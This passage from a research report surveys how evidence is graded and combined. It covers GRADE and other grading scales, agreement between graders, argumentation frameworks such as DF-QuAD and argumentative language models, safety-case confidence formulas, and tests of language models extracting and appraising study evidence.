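GRADE combines all these considerations into one level, whereas experts in some other fields keep them apart.

In climate assessments, experts base their confidence in a finding on the strength of the evidence and how well the sources agree, and they often state its likelihood separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent. An expert can therefore call an outcome "likely" with "medium confidence", meaning that the best estimate of its probability is at least 66 percent but the support for that estimate is only moderate. GRADE has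 no separate rating for probability.

The U.S. National Climate Assessment uses a similar scale. Koneru and colleagues divided its key messages into 770 claims. The experts had rated 172 of them very high confidence, 415 high, 170 medium and only 13 low, presumably because assessment authors leave out most claims in which they have little confidence. In a test on these claims, a language model that always answered "high" would match the experts 54 percent of the time.

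Intelligence analysts often use the Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence and later spread to NATO. They rate the source with a letter, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information with a number, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge, so they do not rank below E and 5. A doubtful report from a usually reliable informant gets B4.

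The letter is a credibility label, and the number is closer to an evidence grade. Analysts find it hard to judge the two separately. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) reviews studies in which the letter and the number tended to rise and fall together. The code also relies on analysts knowing when sources are not independent, as with the overlapping vitamin D papers.

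CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is an open database about what mutations in tumours mean for diagnosis, outlook and treatment. Each of its evidence items summarises a finding from one publication and has a level for the kind of evidence:

- A: an established association
- B: clinical trials or other data from groups of patients
- C: case reports
- D: laboratory studies in cells or animals
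- E: indirect inference

Curators separately give each item one to five stars for how good the evidence is for its type, so an excellent mouse study might be level D with five stars and a poor trial level B with two. Another field records whether the item supports the claim, which prevents software from treating strong evidence of no effect as support. But each level applies to a single item, so if five level B items support a claim and five contradict it, all ten are still level B, and someone has to weigh them against one another. GRADE reviewers weigh the evidence before they assign a level.

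### How far do graders agree?

Researchers often measure agreement between two graders with kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

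*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) used a similar scale to test ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, they rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters, it was 0.84 for the students and 0.79 for the members. Asking pairs to agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability.

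When they graded on first impressions, the members were no more consistent than the students, so the improvement probably comes more from the procedure than from experience. But everyone used GRADE after already thinking about the same evidence, which may explain part of the improvement. Some of the researchers had also helped develop GRADE.

Agreement was lower in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, where two reviewers graded 51 outcomes for a real review. Their kappa was 0.44 for the overall grade, 0.84 for consistency, 0.41 for risk of bias and only 0.18 for precision. On directness, one reviewer found no problems, and the two agreed in 41 percent of cases. One pair of reviewers may not be typical. The low agreement on precision is surprising because anyone can read the width of an interval, but the reviewers may have used different thresholds for deciding whether it was too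 wide.

Published reviews also apply different rules under the name of GRADE. Many judge inconsistency by I², the percentage of variation between trials that chance does not explain. *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* lowers the grade by one level when I² reaches 25 percent. *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Endogenous Estrogens and Body Composition* usually sets the limit at 50 percent, and lowers the grade only if the reviewers cannot explain the variation. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution* sets it at 75 percent. The 2025 figure for vitamin D was 26 percent, which is over the limit only under the first of these rules.

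Only the soccer rule would lower the vitamin D grade for inconsistency. However, the soccer reviewers do not consider publication bias, so their rules might still lead to "moderate", for a different reason than Jolliffe's team gave. A record that stored only the word "moderate" would not show which reason led to the grade.

Reviews also differ in how many serious flaws make a study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws. They consider one or two reasonable and three or more questionable, and doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains* compares the usual method with one based on the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. The two methods agreed only moderately, and the newer one can lead to lower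 grades.

### Do high grades survive later evidence?

GRADE's early definitions of its grades were predictions about further research. According to *Evidence-based medicine*, "high" meant that further research was unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and "low" meant that it was very likely to. Researchers can test these predictions by waiting for further research or simulating it.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested whether evidence grades predict how well estimates hold up in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They started from 37 Cochrane reports with high-graded results and prepared 160 documents that presented weaker or stronger bodies of evidence on the same questions. Professional reviewers graded these documents, and the team checked whether each estimate agreed with the one in the Cochrane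 report. High-graded estimates held up less often than respondents to an international survey had expected, and low-graded ones held up more often.

The team also calculated a concordance index, which is the chance that a stable estimate has a higher grade than an unstable one. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. However, every question in the study eventually had high-grade evidence. Early estimates on such questions may be unusually sound, so low grades might be better at predicting unstable estimates on other questions.

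Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared original Cochrane reviews with their updates and reached a somewhat more favourable result. High-graded evidence changed less often than low-graded evidence, but effect sizes did not systematically differ between the two. Grades therefore seem to help predict what later research will find, though much less than their names suggest.

Whether a grade failed can also depend on how the grade is defined. Vitamin D's "high" grade from 2017 failed under the old definition, because later trials reduced confidence in the estimate. It may have held up under the current definition, which concerns how close the estimate is to the true effect, because the 2025 estimate of 0.94 lies within the 2017 interval of 0.81 to 0.96.

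The 2017 result for severely deficient people held up much less well. The odds ratio was 0.30 for those who took daily or weekly doses, but by 2025 it was 0.98 for those on any schedule. Martineau and colleagues had used GRADE only for the main benefit and safety outcomes. But their abstract gives the high rating after the subgroup results and refers to "these analyses", so software that extracted claims from the abstract could easily have given the 0.30 result a high rating too.

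Medical reversals, in which a trial finds that a standard practice does not work or does more harm than good, look like even clearer failures. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found those reversals among more than 3,000 trials in three leading journals. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of a single journal, found 363 articles that tested an established practice, of which 146 reversed it and 138 supported it.

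Neither count measures how often high grades fail. Doctors had adopted some of these practices without good trials, so GRADE users might have given them low grades from the start. For example, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause prevented heart disease, but a large trial later found that it did not. Researchers may also be more likely to test practices they already doubt, so 146 out of 363 is probably not the failure rate for medicine as a whole.

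Evidence grades derived from the catalogue can easily mislead. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used 395 of the reversed practices as examples of false claims with strong evidence, and graded each "high" unless an annotation pointed to "moderate". But a practice can become standard without strong evidence, so these grades may partly reflect how widely doctors accepted the practice.

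### Why a grade is not a probability

It would be convenient to store "high" as 0.95 and "moderate" as 0.8, but the vitamin D result shows why this doesn't work. Suppose that the 2025 analysis were free of bias and that nobody knew anything else about vitamin D. The logarithm of the odds ratio would then follow a roughly normal distribution around log 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.033. That gives these probabilities:

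| Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Vitamin D prevents at least some infections | About 97% |
| It spares at least 10 people per 1,000 an infection | About 75% |
| It spares at least 20 people per 1,000 an infection | About 29% |

All three come from the same body of evidence, which has a single published grade of moderate. Each probability should also be lower because of the missing trials, but the grade doesn't indicate by how much.

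The probability also depends on what people knew before the studies. Low-grade evidence hardly changes a well-informed person's opinion. For example, the claims that a new antibiotic works and that a homeopathic pill works could have the same low grade, but the antibiotic probably works if it closely resembles several effective ones, while the pill probably doesn't.

Researchers could try to turn grades into probabilities by measuring how often claims with each grade turn out to be right. These probabilities would apply only to similar claims graded under similar rules. They would also be hard to measure, because the only check on a claim is usually more evidence, which may itself be wrong. Gartlehner's 2016 results suggest that the probabilities for different grades might be quite close together.

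### Why grades from different systems do not merge

Levels with the same name can mean different things on different scales. In the Fourth National Climate Assessment, "high" confidence requires only moderate evidence and medium consensus among experts, while "very high" requires strong evidence and high consensus. Treating the assessment's "high" as equal to GRADE's "high" would overstate the certainty of a climate finding.

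Converting different grading systems to one scale can obscure what the grades mean. Tayebi Arasteh combined 20,611 graded claims from four sources into one dataset and gave each a level from high to very low. One source is the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. The task force gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does net harm, and an I when the evidence is insufficient. Tayebi Arasteh converted both to "very low", so good evidence against a service received the same label as a lack of evidence. He converted the task force's C to "low", although a C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small.

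Another 19,870 claims, or 96 percent of the total, came from a database of single trials. A trial was graded "moderate" if it was in the database's top band for rigour, "low" if it was in the middle band and "very low" if it was in the bottom band. A trial's grade could therefore fall just because better trials were added to the database. Tayebi Arasteh published the full mapping, so readers can find these problems. But any test of language models on such data partly measures how well the models match the mapping.

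It is safer to store each grade with the name of its grading system, what it grades, and the reasons for it. Software could then cautiously compare vitamin D's "moderate" rating with other GRADE ratings, without having to invent an equivalent grade for climate evidence.

### The case for grading anyway

Gartlehner, who led the discouraging 2016 study, still recommends GRADE. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024) advise teams doing rapid reviews, which take short cuts to save time, to apply it in full where they can. They attribute its wide adoption to the transparent, explicit judgements it requires. On this view, a grade is valuable mainly for the reasons given with it. A reader who thinks that the lopsided vitamin D funnel plot has nothing to do with missing trials can restore the level deducted for it and arrive at "high", which would be impossible with only a reviewer's general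 impression.

Guyatt and colleagues cannot say how many flaws should make a study high risk. They want reviewers to state the number they chose and explain why, so that others can see where a disagreement comes from.

This is a good defence of the procedure, but a weaker one of a label shown without its reasons. In a response to *Why Core GRADE is needed*, one reader complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining them rigorously. Leaving out the reasons makes this easier. Transparency also doesn't make the grades more accurate, so an assistant that repeated them would pass on their errors. It could still give the reason for vitamin D's moderate rating, which the user could check, but only if the curator had stored that reason in the record.

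## How do argumentation frameworks turn support and attack into a degree of strength?

The reasons behind an evidence grade often conflict. For vitamin D, the pooled trials slightly favour supplements, but some unfavourable trials seem to be missing. GRADE reviewers weigh such reasons by judgement. An argumentation framework stores the reasons as a graph and uses a fixed rule to work out the conclusion, so software can update it whenever someone adds a study or an objection.

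In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts:

| Part | What it does | Vitamin D example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | States the conclusion | Vitamin D prevents some respiratory infections |
| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | The pooled odds ratio in 40 trials was 0.94 |
| Warrant | Links the data to the claim | If people randomly assigned to a treatment catch fewer infections, the treatment probably prevented them |
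| Backing | Justifies the warrant | Randomisation makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences |
| Qualifier | Says how firmly the claim holds | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Says when the claim would fail | Unless unfavourable trials are missing |

An evidence grade is a kind of qualifier. Toulmin's scheme includes a qualifier but gives no method for choosing one. Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that work in this tradition generally does not treat an argument's strength as something to measure or calculate.

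### Accepting and rejecting arguments

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung made the calculation possible by leaving out the inner parts of arguments. A framework in the style of Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, contains only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Here are three arguments about vitamin D:

- A: Vitamin D prevents infections, because the pooled trials favour it.
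- B: The pooled result is unreliable, because unfavourable small trials are missing. (B attacks A.)
- C: No trials are missing. The small trials found larger benefits because their staff followed the treatment plan more faithfully. (C attacks B.)

The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to compute the grounded extension. This starts with the arguments that have no attackers, then repeatedly adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, until no more can be added. Here C has no attackers, so it goes in first. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so A goes in next, and the grounded extension is {A, C}. Without C, it would be {B}, and the case for vitamin D would fail.

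If B also attacks C, perhaps because someone has found unpublished trials, every argument has an attacker. The procedure then has nowhere to start, and the grounded extension is empty. Less cautious methods allow either {B} or {A, C}. In an example from a guide by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, the grass is wet because of either rain or a sprinkler. Each explanation attacks the other, so there are two acceptable sets. Adding the argument that the sprinkler is off because it's cloudy leaves only rain. An accepted argument has survived only the objections that someone listed, and the guide stresses that the method is about consistency, not truth.

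Dung's framework lacks two things that graded evidence needs. It has no links for support, so a second trial with the same result could not strengthen A. It also has no degrees of strength, so an anecdote that attacked A would defeat it as thoroughly as a large trial would, unless someone added a reply. Micropublications have links for both support and challenge, but those links have no weights either.

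### Adding support and strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before any support or attack is considered. A rule then combines the base scores with the attacks and supports to calculate each argument's final strength.

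A common rule is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* because an earlier rule could make the result jump suddenly. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters, s₁ to sₙ, into one total:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The attackers' strengths combine in the same way into a total A. If an argument has no supporters or no attackers, that total is 0. The rule then moves the base score b towards 1 if the supporters are stronger and towards 0 if the attackers are:

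- If S > A, the strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A).
- If A ≥ S, the strength is b − b(A − S).

Suppose the claim that vitamin D prevents infections has a base score of 0.5 (all scores here are invented). It is supported by the pooled trials, at 0.8, and the role of vitamin D in the immune system, at 0.5, and attacked by the argument that trials are missing, at 0.6. The supporters' combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the attacker's. The claim's score therefore moves 30 percent of the way from 0.5 to 1, ending at 0.65.

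When arguments have supporters and attackers of their own, the calculation starts with the arguments that have none and works inwards to the claim. If someone adds an attacking argument of strength 0.5 against the argument about missing trials, that argument falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the claim rises to 0.8.

The claim's final strength also depends on its base score. With the original three arguments, a claim that started at 0.1 would end at 0.37, and one that started at 0.8 would end at 0.86. So two people who agreed on every argument could still reach opposite verdicts if they gave the claim different base scores.

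### Counting the same study twice

If a curator mistakenly enters the pooled trials twice, as two supporters of 0.8 each, the supporters' total becomes 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.98, and the claim rises from 0.65 to 0.69 without any new evidence. Listing the three overlapping vitamin D papers as separate supporters would have much the same effect.

Repeating the same support can also reverse the result. Suppose a claim starts with a strength of 0.5 and has an attacker of strength 0.6. One supporter of strength 0.2 leaves the claim at 0.3. Ten copies of that supporter have a combined strength of 0.89, which raises the claim to 0.65. A weak study repeated in ten news articles could therefore outweigh a good objection if each article counts as a separate supporter.

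This happens because the formula for the supporters' total is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. That formula is reasonable for separate trials by separate teams, but not for copies. A cautious alternative would be to count only the strongest supporter. This would stop copies from adding strength, but it would also ignore real confirmation by a second team.

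Merging dependent arguments before calculating strength would be better. Software could do this if provenance records listed the trials behind each paper. Otherwise, the model or the curator would have to identify the overlap.

### Letting a language model supply the arguments

People rarely write argument graphs for ordinary questions, so Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models write them. A model writes a short argument for a claim and another against it, then gives each a base score by rating how compelling it is from 0 to 100 percent. Ordinary software then uses DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's strength and declares the claim true if the result is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of the first two arguments.

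They tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. For comparison, they asked the models directly whether each claim was true, asked for a percentage confidence in it, or had them reason step by step first (chain of thought). GPT-4o mini gave some of the best results, and the larger GPT-4o took only the medical test. The table shows accuracy with one argument on each side:

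| Method | TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% | 85% |
| Percentage confidence | 79% | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% | 85% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% | 74% |
| Arguments, model scores the claim too | 81% | 74% | 71% | 83% |

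When the claim has a starting score of 0.5, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, and accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct question. Letting the model set the starting score recovers most of this loss. But that score is the model's percentage confidence in the claim, which is itself one of the comparison methods. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, adding the two arguments to that score changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, so almost all of the accuracy comes from the models' prior opinions.

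*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined arguments from three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and used GPT-4o mini to score them. With the claim fixed at 0.5, one layer of arguments gave 71.5 percent accuracy on TruthfulClaim, 69.5 on StrategyClaim and 58.0 on MedClaim, compared with 71.0, 65.2 and 60.2 for the best single small model on each set.

Accuracy rose by about 13 points on average when GPT-4o mini also scored the claim itself. With two layers of arguments, accuracy was 83.7, 80.4 and 73.3 percent on the three datasets, compared with 80.2, 79.4 and 76.0 percent for GPT-4o mini alone. The small models' arguments may have helped a little on the first two datasets, but they seem to have hurt accuracy on the third, which contains medical claims, because the small models have less medical knowledge.

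The DF-QuAD formula did have an advantage over free debate. Ng and colleagues also had pairs of small models debate each claim, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When Mistral and Phi-3 debated claims from TruthfulClaim, accuracy ranged from 61 to 84 percent, depending on which model spoke first and which side each argued. The same pair reached about 82 percent with DF-QuAD, which has no speaking order.

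The team also tried merging similar arguments from different models, which should reduce double counting. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points, but the software merged arguments with similar meanings, which is a poor test of whether they rest on the same evidence. This method can merge nearly identical sentences from two independent trials and miss differently worded summaries of the same trial.

### Is the result a measure of certainty?

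Nothing in the rule makes a strength of 0.65 a 65 percent probability that the claim is true. The base scores have no single meaning either, because Freedman and colleagues' prompt asks the model to consider both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. For example, vitamin D almost certainly has a role in the immune system, but this is weak evidence that supplements prevent colds. If a model gave this argument 0.9 because it is true, the argument would outweigh the pooled trials.

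The rule also gives the same result for conflict and for ignorance. A claim with a base score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whether it has no arguments or has a supporter of 0.9 and an attacker of 0.9. A user can't tell from the final number whether nobody has studied the question or good studies disagree. Some other systems separate the two cases. Jøsang's opinion triangle, for example, divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1.

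The number depends on the choice of rule as well. Freedman and colleagues also tried the quadratic energy model, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get an energy E. If E is positive, the claim moves from its base score towards 1 by the fraction E² / (1 + E²). If E is negative, it moves towards 0 by the same fraction. For a claim that starts at 0.5, the two rules give these results:

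| Arguments | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supporter of 0.3 and no attackers | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Supporters of 0.8 and 0.5, attacker of 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the 0.8 supporter counted three times | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The two rules were nearly equally accurate. Their accuracy was identical when the claim started at 0.5 and had one argument on each side, because both rules then put the claim above 0.5 whenever the supporting argument has the higher score. Accuracy tests therefore cannot show which rule gives the better degree of certainty.

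The wording of the prompts also has a large effect. In a pilot test with the model Mixtral on 200 claims from TruthfulClaim, Freedman and colleagues changed only the prompt for scoring arguments, and accuracy rose from 56 to 71 percent.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to get the base scores, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. One method asked the model for a score. The other three had the model produce ten samples and measured how well they agreed, on the theory that samples agree more when the model is confident. Asking for a score was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 settings and was never significantly worse than the best. The comparison somewhat favoured this method, because the team had to rescale the other methods' scores to fit between 0 and 1, which probably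 made them less accurate. The team also ran each setting only once.

Zhou and colleagues also treated the final strengths as probabilities and computed Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. With base scores from simple asking, GPT-4o mini scored below 0.25 in all 12 of its settings. The two smaller models scored above 0.25 in 11 of their 24 settings, where a user would have done better to assume 0.5 every time than to treat the strengths as probabilities.

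The probabilities can also get worse while accuracy barely changes. When Llama set the starting scores of the StrategyClaim claims itself, instead of starting them all at 0.5, its accuracy with one argument on each side went from 59.4 to 60.0 percent, but its Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.324. Stating 60 percent confidence in every verdict would have scored 0.24, so the final strengths must have been far too extreme. GPT-4o mini's best result was a Brier score of 0.135 at 81.6 percent accuracy. A constant confidence of 81.6 percent would have scored 0.150, so its strengths did help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare these strengths with the model's plain stated confidence, so the arguments may not have contributed to the improvement.

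### Tests on safety arguments

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. Companies that run railways, oil platforms and other dangerous systems often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Several researchers have proposed formulas that turn such an argument into a numerical level of confidence.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these proposals. They reproduced each published example where they could, then changed it slightly to see whether the result still made sense. They found examples with implausible results for nine. Two others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for the test.

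Some formulas let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example, a formula rates the support for "all identified hazards are dealt with" at 0.80 when a safety argument has good evidence on each of 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that strongly suggests the hazard is still there. The rating fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable.

The result could also depend on how the engineers divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway kept the bad evidence but listed 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the rating dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence about it were the same.

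DF-QuAD was not among the 12, but it has the same weakness. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one attacking argument of strength 0.9, its final strength is 0.45 and the verdict is "false". If a model splits the supporting argument into two and gives each 0.8, the claim's strength rises to 0.53 and the verdict becomes "true".

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that the formulas need. Only two of the 12 proposals came with any empirical evidence. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. For the other, an experiment with 31 master's students found that the formula differed from the students' judgements by about as much as their own judgements differed when they assessed the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same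 students to set the formula's parameters.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend calculating confidence numerically, but only as a last step. In their method, assessors first check that the conclusion follows logically from the evidence and resolve every serious objection. An argument with strong evidence that one hazard remains would fail the first check, so averaging could not hide the problem.

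Bloomfield and Rushby are less worried that the result can depend on how people divide up an argument. In their version of the example, a formula averages the confidence in two parts, 95 and 50 percent, to get 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger part into ten parts of 95 percent each raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign, and sensible assessors would lower the scores.

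This is a reasonable answer for engineers who can see the whole argument, but it works less well for argumentative language models. In Freedman and colleagues' method, the scoring prompt contains only one argument and the statement it supports or attacks, so the model cannot detect that someone has split a larger argument. The method also calculates strength without first resolving objections. An assistant could adopt the safer order by checking for any single objection that would defeat the claim before computing its strength.

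### Seeing and contesting each step

Freedman and colleagues base their case more on transparency than on accuracy. They argue that the user can see exactly how the verdict follows from the arguments and scores, whereas a model's written chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer. The user can also correct a step. In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument scored 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

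They also proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's strength, and raising one on the other side cannot increase it. Such a correction may have no effect, however. Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that a single supporter of strength 1 brings the supporters' total to 1, whatever the other supporters are. If a user then discredited one of the others, the claim's strength would not change.

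Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) built a public website, *ArgLLM-App*, that lets people do this. Users can move a slider to change any base score, add arguments, upload documents for the model to draw on, and choose among three rules. The app generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overwhelming people. Its developers have not yet reported a study of whether users find the mistakes.

Being able to contest a verdict is an advantage over a bare number, but the graph shows only how 0.9 and 0.6 lead to the verdict, not why the model chose 0.9. This problem is worst in the more accurate version, where most of the accuracy comes from the model's score for the claim itself, which comes with no visible reasons. The guarantee also holds whether or not the user is right. For example, someone who has already bought vitamin D pills can lower the score for missing trials until the verdict favors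 the purchase.

Claim records could help by replacing some of the model's scores with expert grades, which none of these experiments tried. A curator would first have to turn "moderate" into a number, although a grade is not a probability. Expert grades could also introduce double counting. Jolliffe's team chose "moderate" for vitamin D because trials seem to be missing. If the graph used that grade as the strength of the pooled trials and also listed the missing trials as an attacker, the claim would lose strength twice for one flaw. To avoid this, the curator would need to know the reason for each deduction.

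## Can language models write the records and assign the grades?

People write few claim records by hand, so an assistant could rely on them for ordinary questions only if software wrote most of them. The software would have to find a claim in a paper, extract the people studied, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the result, and link each one to the passage it came from. It would then have to judge how well the researchers ran the study. Finally, it would have to assign an evidence grade, which requires looking at every relevant study, not just one paper.

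Language models are good at answering a narrow question about one trial, but they make many more mistakes when assembling a full record. An evidence grade also depends on choices that aren't stated in any paper.

### Extracting what a paper found

In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) tested five models on 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four models with open weights: Gemma 4 31B, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The models had to fill in fixed fields, including the population, place, sample size, variables, units, statistical method and effect size. Tan had annotated every paper by hand to provide the correct answers.

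Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct items that the model extracted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Task | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| One descriptive field, such as the sample size | F1 of 65.5 |
| Linked descriptive fields, such as a population with its sample size | F1 of 42.7 |
| One analytical field, such as the outcome | F1 of 64.0 |
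| Linked analytical fields, such as two variables with their effect size | F1 of 42.5 |
| An exact figure about the studies, such as the median sample size | 39.0% correct |
| An exact figure about the analyses, such as the number of different variables | 2.3% correct |

The scores fall sharply when fields have to be linked correctly. For example, a model reading the 2025 vitamin D paper might find both the overall odds ratio (0.94) and the one for severely deficient people (0.98), but swap them. Some errors are only differences in detail. When Tan and colleagues also accepted answers that were vaguer than the annotation, the score rose to 71.3 for linked descriptive fields, but only to 47.2 for linked analytical fields.

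Exact figures are so often wrong because one missed or invented item spoils them. If software extracted the results of 40 trials, with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 40 right only 13 percent of the time. Giving the models one paper at a time, instead of about ten, raised the score for linked analytical fields from 38.1 to 48.3, but exact figures about the analyses were still almost always wrong.

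The models had no tools, so they could not run code to make counting easier. GPT-5.4 also dates from March 2026, so current systems probably do better. But more powerful models were not always better at extraction. When given one paper at a time, the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 56.6 on linked analytical fields, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.9.

A pooled estimate is less sensitive to errors than an exact count, since one wrong number among 40 barely moves an average. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a whole meta-analysis, and the system's pooled effects were close to those of human experts. But averaging helps only if some errors are too high and others too low.

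### Calibrated answers about single trials

A reviewer could tolerate extraction errors if the software indicated which answers to check. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B to do this. Someone must first find the claim and give the model the trial's text and the names of the treatment, comparison and outcome. The model then gives the probabilities that the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly differ.

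On 1,218 questions about 333 trials, the model was right 92.7 percent of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.017. Of the 80 percent of answers it was most confident in, 2.6 percent were wrong. About one in four of the other 243 answers was wrong. Those answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a reviewer with limited time should check them.

Li gave the same text to Gemma 4 31B without training it for the task. It was right 87.5 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.028. The training clearly improved accuracy, but the difference in calibration could be due to chance. Li had adjusted both models' probabilities using a separate set of questions. The adjustment divided the small model's raw scores by 1.34, which made its probabilities less extreme and cut its calibration error from 0.037 to 0.017.

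When Li swapped the treatment and the comparison in the question, the small model's "increased" answers should have become "decreased" and vice versa, but only 67 percent of them did. A record with this mistake would show vitamin D's slight benefit as a slight harm. If the software tended to make the same mistake on many trials, pooling the trials' results would not remove it.

The model may also have memorized some of the trials, because the answers have been public since 2019. Its F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers, was 0.44 with no article, 0.53 with the title alone, and 0.92 with the full input. The model's answers therefore depend mostly on the article, but Li could not tell whether the titles helped by stating the result or by triggering recall of a memorized trial.

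Li's model does not show which sentence supports its answer, but other systems must show their sources. For example, *MetaRigor* (2026), an automated system for meta-analysis, must link every number it uses to the original text. A person can then check the number quickly, but a program that only searches the text for the number can miss errors. For instance, 0.88 appears in the 2025 vitamin D paper as the lower end of the interval, so such a program would accept it even if it were wrongly reported as the odds ratio.

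### Judging how well a study was done

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human experts on a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions. The checklist covers how fully a paper reports a type of analysis that sorts people into groups by how they change over time. The models were GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Magistral Small, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3-Next 80B. For each question, software retrieved the ten most relevant passages, and the model gave a reason, a quotation and an answer.

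On 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, kappa between each model and the experts ranged from 0.31 to 0.52. The models often accepted partial reporting as complete. For example, when asked whether a paper gives the size of each group for every statistical model the researchers tried, the language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for just one or a few.

The team split or reworded the unclear questions and dropped four, and kappa for the same studies rose to between 0.42 and 0.73. Dropping hard questions probably explains part of the rise, but kappa was similar (0.41 to 0.72) on two other topics that the team had not used to find the problems.

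A model can agree well with experts on single questions and still rank studies differently from them. GPT-5 mini agreed best with the experts on the revised questions for the stress disorder studies, but the ranking from its total scores had the lowest correlation of any model's with the experts' ranking (0.41).

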